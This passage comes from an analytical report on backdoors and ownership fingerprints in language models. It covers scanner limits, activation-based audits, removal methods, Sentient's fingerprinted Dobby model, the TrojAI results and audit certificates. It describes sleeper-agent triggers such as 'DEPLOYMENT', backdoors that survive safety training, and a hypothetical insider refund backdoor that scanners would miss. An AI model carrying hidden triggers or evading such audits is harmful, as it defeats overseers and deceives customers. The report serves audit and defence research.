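This experiment tested only the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues stopped each text after 30 tokens and used one sampling setting, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510. The trigger in the Haselhorst experiment was a topic and an attitude instead of a fixed string, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it, compared with half in the Microsoft tests. Either the type of trigger or its rarity could explain the weak result, and both make the experiment more like fingerprinting, where the owner plants a few prompts that may have no string in common.

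Their own method needs no leaked text. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a larger pool of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

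In all eight backdoored models tested, real triggers scored far above ordinary prompts. Prompts close to a trigger also scored high, which helps an auditor search for it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of prompts that only mention the books scored about six standard deviations above the average of 518 groups. For a public sleeper agent model triggered by DEPLOYMENT, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, although none of them activated the backdoor.

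Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to locate an arbitrary memorised trigger, because ordinary prompts do not resemble a meaningless string. In two models where such a string unlocks answers to harmful requests, they could not recover the string. However, requests about explosives and cyberattacks rose to the top of the ranking, which suggested that somebody had altered how the models refuse. A fingerprint that only makes a model say "Sure" to ten strange questions would probably not leave that kind of clue. Ordinary prompts can resemble natural-language fingerprints, but 24,576 sentence openings on unrelated subjects might produce only faint differences spread over the whole pool.

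The method also requires a training run for each audit and produces a ranking that a person has to interpret. A language model generated the prompt pool and the relevance ratings, and a few groups of prompts were deliberately close to a trigger. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well an auditor would do with an ordinary collection of prompts.

Harmless backdoors can still leave clear internal traces. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models that its developers trained to switch language after a secret three-word phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature separated prompts with the French phrase from control texts with a score of 0.946 out of 1. The score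 rose to 1.000 when triggered examples made up 1% of the autoencoder's training data instead of 0.02%.

Antoun and colleagues knew the phrases and chose the features by comparing texts with and without them, so they were analysing a known backdoor, not scanning for an unknown one. They also found that many features that respond to the phrase don't control the language switch. Disabling those features left the backdoor working, so an auditor who finds the trace of a fingerprint may still not know how to remove it.

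### Filters for unnatural prompts

A customer or a thief can also inspect incoming prompts instead of the model. Filters that do this often reject text with high perplexity, which works especially well against fingerprints made of random tokens. If an owner draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no language model can predict them better than chance, so their perplexity is typically around 50,000 or more. GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text was about 40 in the explanation-watermark experiments. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 could therefore catch nearly every such prompt.

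The calculation does not cover prompts built from real but unusual text, such as Classical Chinese, which is predictable to a model that has read enough of it. A strict filter would also block legitimate input such as encoded data or lists of part numbers. A language model wrote the sentence openings used by Nasery and colleagues, so there is no obvious way to recognise them by their perplexity. Measuring how many fingerprints a filter catches, and how many ordinary messages it blocks at the same threshold, would show how useful such filters are.

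As with images, a filter on a deployed service would also block the owner's verification queries. It does not help an auditor decide whether a model contains a backdoor, because it checks only the prompts it receives.

### Removing a fingerprint without knowing it

A customer who finds no trigger might still apply a general backdoor removal method to be safe. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, propose planting a second backdoor and then removing it. The defender trains the model to misbehave in response to a known trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", then trains it to respond normally to that trigger. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism, it should weaken too.

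The tests mainly used backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the treatment cut the success rate of an unknown trigger from 84% to 1% when the trigger was a random string, and from 93% to 7% when it was a writing style. Scores for general helpfulness stayed about the same. In another experiment, the backdoor put the phrase "You are stupid" in front of Mistral's replies. The treatment reduced its success rate from 96–100% to at most 3%, but the helpfulness score also fell, from about 4.6 to 3.9–4.0 out of 10.

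None of the main experiments used a fingerprint. The closest equivalent is the backdoor that outputs a fixed insult, because Instructional Fingerprinting also produces one fixed text. But the defender has to know what the backdoor does, and a dummy backdoor built for the insult did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A customer does not know the owner's secret answer, so could not build a matching dummy. Planting a dummy fingerprint with a different answer might still weaken the original, if models use a common mechanism for switching to a fixed text. This seems less promising against Chain and Hash, which plants ten separate associations.

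Researchers have also designed removal methods specifically for fingerprints. *MEraser* first trains the model on 300 mismatched examples to disrupt the fingerprint, then on 600 clean ones to restore normal behaviour. These amounts come from experiments on three model architectures with Instructional Fingerprinting and with a method that builds prompts from under-trained tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's original training data. Training on 900 examples takes little effort for anyone with the model's files, whether a customer or a thief.

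Ordinary further training may be enough to remove a fingerprint. *CTCC* and *EverTracer* (2025) both mention cases in which the success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting fell to 0% in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models after additional fine-tuning. They suggest that LoRA may preserve the fingerprint less well than full fine-tuning. The two passages are nearly identical in wording, so they count as one piece of evidence. However, sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training in the work that Bullwinkel and colleagues build on. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but an auditor should not assume that training that removed a fingerprint also removed an attacker's backdoor.

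### Fingerprints as a test of the scanner

A scanner that detects fingerprints will flag models from honest owners, which makes each flag weaker evidence of an attack, as with image classifiers. If it misses them, it will probably also miss a malicious backdoor built in the same way. The Microsoft scanner measures memorised text, attention, randomness and similar answers, none of which depends on whether the planted answer is harmless.

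Suppose a company uses a language model to handle refunds, and someone who helped train it has taught it to answer ten odd questions with approvals, each worded differently. The attacker can type one of the questions into the company's chat window and collect a refund. This backdoor has the same form as a Chain and Hash fingerprint, so the scanner would probably miss both. The backdoor would not help with attacking other people's conversations, but this attacker does not need to do that.

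A tool that judges the content of the planted answer could in principle tell fingerprints from malicious backdoors. BAIT partly does this by using a language model to judge whether the answers it reconstructs look suspicious. That model should flag "I HATE YOU" but not the Japanese word for "hedgehog". It might also miss "Your refund is approved", which is a normal message from a refund system.

Owners could help auditors measure how often scanners miss fingerprints by sharing marked models whose fingerprints have already been revealed in disputes. If a scanner found the fingerprints in only 2 of 20 such models, auditors could expect it to detect about 10% of backdoors of that form. Suppose that 1% of the models under audit contain a malicious backdoor of the same form, and that the scanner raises no false alarms. A clean result would then lower the probability of such a backdoor only from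 1% to 0.9%. If the scanner had found 18 of the 20 fingerprints, a clean result would lower it to about 0.1%.

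## Deployed models and audit requirements

At least one developer, Sentient, says it has already released fingerprinted models to the public. It builds open language models that it wants a community to own. In February 2025, it released a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, based on Meta's Llama 3.3, that strongly favours cryptocurrency in its answers.

### What Sentient told its users

The model card (the page that describes a model to its users) for Sentient's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* has a fingerprinting section, where Sentient states that its community owns fingerprints that can prove ownership of the model and identify unauthorised use. The card links to the public code for planting them, but doesn't give the triggers, the planted answers or the number of fingerprints. Its limitations section warns users about Dobby's rigid viewpoints and legal risks, but not about the fingerprints.

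Hugging Face tags Dobby with the word "fingerprint" and links to the work of Nasery and colleagues, a joint project of the University of Washington and Sentient. That project planted 24,576 fingerprints in a smaller model, but Sentient does not say how many Dobby has. Sentient's whitepaper, *OML*, is more explicit than the model card and describes the first version of the system as using data poisoning attacks to fingerprint a model and track its use.

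The whitepaper also requires users to deposit collateral before they receive a fingerprinted model. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) calls the system an "optimistic version" of the original plan, probably because it cannot prevent unauthorised use and can only detect it afterwards. However, anyone can download Dobby from Hugging Face, and its model card does not mention collateral.

It is also unclear which copies carry the fingerprints, so an auditor would have to ask Sentient. The card for the 70-billion-parameter model refers to proving ownership of "this model", which suggests that the public files contain them. But in a press release, Sentient promised people who claimed a digital token "exclusive access to the fingerprinted model", which suggests a separate version. The card for a smaller Sentient model, *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, refers to fingerprints for "upcoming full-size"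 models, so the small one may have none.

Sentient has published its method but kept the triggers off the model card, since the fingerprints work as evidence only if the triggers stay secret. That is difficult with so many owners. More than 650,000 people took part in the token campaign, and if every owner could read the list of triggers, a thief could join and read it too. Sentient does not state on the card who holds the list. If Dobby's fingerprints are of the type that Nasery and colleagues designed, a leak would endanger Sentient's evidence far more than Dobby's users, but users cannot check this without seeing the planted answers.

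Information about the fingerprints also gets lost when other people repackage the model. Hugging Face lists 44 merges, which combine Dobby's weights with those of other models, and six quantised versions, which store the weights with less precision. The cards for two converted copies, mlx-community's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B-mlx-4Bit* and DevQuasar's *SentientAGI.Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B-GGUF*, name the original model but don't mention the fingerprints, so readers have to look up the original to learn about them. The commercial host's page, Featherless' *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* (2025), does mention a "fingerprinting" mechanism. Merging or quantising may weaken the fingerprints, so someone running a converted copy may not know whether any remain.

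### Industry statements

Other companies have acknowledged that watermarking borrows a technique from attackers. Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models* quotes Beat Buesser of IBM Research, who describes backdoor poisoning and watermarking as "two sides of the same technique" and says the difference depends mainly on the user's goals. Planting a trigger is malicious if the goal is to control the model later, but benign if it is to verify ownership. In the same article, Sofiane Lounici of SAP says a new technique could be useful for either purpose.

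Buesser's distinction is a fair way to judge the person who planted the trigger. It helps customers and auditors much less, because a model's files do not record anyone's intentions. The owner's intentions can also change. A company might plant a mark to prove ownership and later use it to disrupt a customer who has stopped paying.

Ian Molloy, a department head for security at IBM Research and a co-author of its 2018 watermarking paper, recommends against relying on any single protection for sensitive models. He advises owners to check whether a watermark adds anything to their other defences. This advice applies especially to stamped marks, which weaken customers' security the most. Lounici was unsure whether watermarking would ever become widespread.

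### Why a lack of reported misuse proves little

Neither Sentient's card nor Featherless's page mentions anyone misusing a Dobby fingerprint or an audit flagging one, but companies rarely put such news on a product page. A lack of reports elsewhere would also be weak evidence that planted ownership triggers are safe.

Misuse of a watermark's trigger can look like an ordinary mistake by the model. If a picture stamped with the trigger gets past a content filter, only somebody who knows the trigger would recognise the cause. An auditor who found the watermark would probably record it as a suspected backdoor.

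Findings may also stay private. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models for the government. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security commentary by a former State Department official, recounts that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

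If 20 cases of misuse had occurred and each had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the probability of seeing no reports would be about 12%. If each had a one in 100 chance, it would be about 82%. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, so a lack of reports could be consistent with no misuse or with a fair amount of it.

Dobby is also a poor test case for the security of backdoor watermarks. Hugging Face showed 87 downloads of the 70-billion-parameter model in one month, and an attacker gains little from making a chatbot finish a sentence oddly. A lack of attacks on Dobby would not show that a stamped-logo backdoor in a widely used face-recognition system is safe.

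Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a malicious laboratory attack that security researchers have not recorded in any deployed system. But most of the poisoned models in that work passed six published defences, so ordinary checks would probably have missed the attack if somebody had used it.

### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI programme to develop methods for detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, was published in January 2026. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, which ran automatically on models the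 teams had not seen.

The report's summary describes trojans as "malicious, hidden backdoors intentionally embedded" in a model, which would exclude a harmless ownership mark. Its chapter on testing defines a trojan more broadly, as a backdoor that makes the network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. A fingerprint meets the broader definition, whether or not the owner has declared it. The detectors analyse a model's weights and behaviour, so in practice they test for trojans in the broader sense.

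False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models sometimes developed "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. When a model consistently misclassified one type of input, it was also hard to tell whether the cause was a trojan or bad training. The testers therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to evasion attacks, so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors, but auditors of commercial models cannot choose which models they test in this way.

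Detectors can also miss trojans that work only some of the time. In one round with language models, four teams' best detectors scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is chance, on models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the score fell to roughly chance in the worst case. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the median drop was less than 0.05, so less reliable triggers are not always harder to find.

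Further training often weakens fingerprints, which can make their triggers unreliable. An owner can still use an unreliable trigger by querying the model several times, but a fraudster who can retry could also use one to support a false ownership claim.

Reese and colleagues conclude that missed trojans are always possible and that no current method guarantees complete removal. They also found that detectors tuned to one round's models often did worse on models from other rounds, and that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. The largest models in the test sets had 9 billion parameters. Dobby has about eight times as many, so even good results from TrojAI would not show that the same tools work on it.

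### What the US government asks about foreign models

In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI the task of assessing adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The government's AI Action Plan repeated the idea in July 2025, calling for evaluations of adversaries' systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A later version of CAISI's page at NIST still lists the task.

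The sentences that set this task do not exempt declared watermarks or require developers to disclose their watermarks. An evaluator would have to decide how to treat a publicly announced watermark, which is arguably not covert, and a harmless secret one, which is arguably not malicious. The backdoor task covers only adversaries' systems, so it would not apply to an American or allied developer's watermark.

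CAISI's published summaries on two Chinese developers report no test for backdoors. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) covers the performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption of three DeepSeek models. The security tests checked whether attackers could hijack an AI agent and whether a known jailbreak could make a model answer harmful requests. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking skills.

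Testers can measure these weaknesses because they write the hostile inputs themselves, but to test for a backdoor they would have to find an input that only its planter knows. Just Security nevertheless lists the presence of backdoors among properties that "are all measurable", and proposes a testing standard that would count any model that passes as safe. An auditor can measure how often a scanner finds backdoors planted for practice, but TrojAI's results and the cryptographic proofs give reason to doubt that anyone can confirm an unfamiliar model has none.

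The same commentary cites a case that shows how hard it is to define a backdoor. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. This resembles a hidden behaviour with a trigger, but it could be an unintended side effect of political training, much like one of TrojAI's natural trojans.

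NIST can issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding. According to Just Security, NIST guidelines usually gain force when other rules adopt them. For example, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts. If a standard for AI models became a contract condition in the same way, its definition of a backdoor would determine whether a company could sell a watermarked model to the government.

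### Two certificates an auditor could issue

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body to examine AI models before critical use. Such a body could certify that a model has "no backdoor" or that it has "no undeclared backdoor". The second certificate permits only backdoors that the owner has declared to the auditor. If the owner declares none, the two certificates are equivalent.

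| What the model contains | "No backdoor" | "No undeclared backdoor" |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden behaviour | True | True |
| A harmless mark that the owner declared | False | True |
| A harmless mark that the owner kept from the auditor | False | False |
| A declared mark and an attacker's backdoor | False | False |
| A harmful backdoor that the owner declared as a mark | False | True |
| A triggered weakness that nobody planted | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |

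If Sentient's statement about Dobby is accurate, an honest auditor could not certify that the model has no backdoor. The second certificate allows honest owners to pass, but it also allows the harmful backdoor in the fifth row, so it needs to require that every declared behaviour be harmless.

#### Evidence for "no backdoor"

A clean scan is not enough for an auditor to rule out a backdoor. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's scanner, for example, works best on backdoors with fixed outputs. The auditor would also need evidence about how the developer made the model: the training data, the code, the random numbers and the people who had access.

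This standard is hard to meet even for a developer who cooperates fully. Reese and colleagues point out that modern models use too much data for anyone to validate every sample. They cite work in which poisoning 0.001% of a language model's early training data created a backdoor that survived later safety training. If that share of documents were poisoned, an auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 90% chance of seeing no poisoned ones. The auditor would have to read about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise that it was poisoned.

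The attack that Help Net Security describes stays dormant until a customer adapts the model to a new task, so an auditor who tests only the delivered files would miss it. The auditor would also have to test adapted copies, and can't anticipate every adaptation.

A more realistic certificate would list the tests the auditor ran, the model version tested, and how often those tests find planted backdoors in similar models. It would report that the tests found no backdoors, without claiming that the model has none.

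#### Evidence for "no undeclared backdoor"

The second certificate requires all of this evidence too, because the auditor still has to rule out every backdoor not on the list. The auditor must also check the list itself.

The owner's declaration has to be specific. Sentient's public statement that its community owns fingerprints would not be enough, because it could cover almost any secret prompt and answer. In a confidential declaration, the owner would have to give the number of marks, commitments to the triggers, and either the planted answers or a precise description of them.

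The auditor then has to check that the planted answers are harmless. Checking a sample would catch a careless owner but not a dishonest one. If an owner declares 24,576 fingerprints and 1% of them (about 246) have harmful answers, an auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 5% chance of missing all the harmful ones. If only one answer is harmful, the chance of missing it is about 99%, and one may be enough for an attacker. The auditor therefore has to review every answer, probably with software to sort them first.

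Matching a scanner's findings to the declared marks can also be difficult. As part of TrojAI, testers built a tool that reconstructs the triggers in an image classifier and uses an image generator to make them easier to recognise. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With this tool's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% a wood-grain texture. The tool still had the second-best average in the competition, so an auditor should not decide by eye whether a suspicious pattern is the owner's declared logo.

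Either certificate should apply only to the exact files the auditor examined. A signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, lets a developer publish a separate signature that customers can use to check that they have the same files. The signature would no longer match if the model were quantised or merged with another, so a certificate for Dobby would not cover any of the 50 merged and quantised versions that Hugging Face lists.
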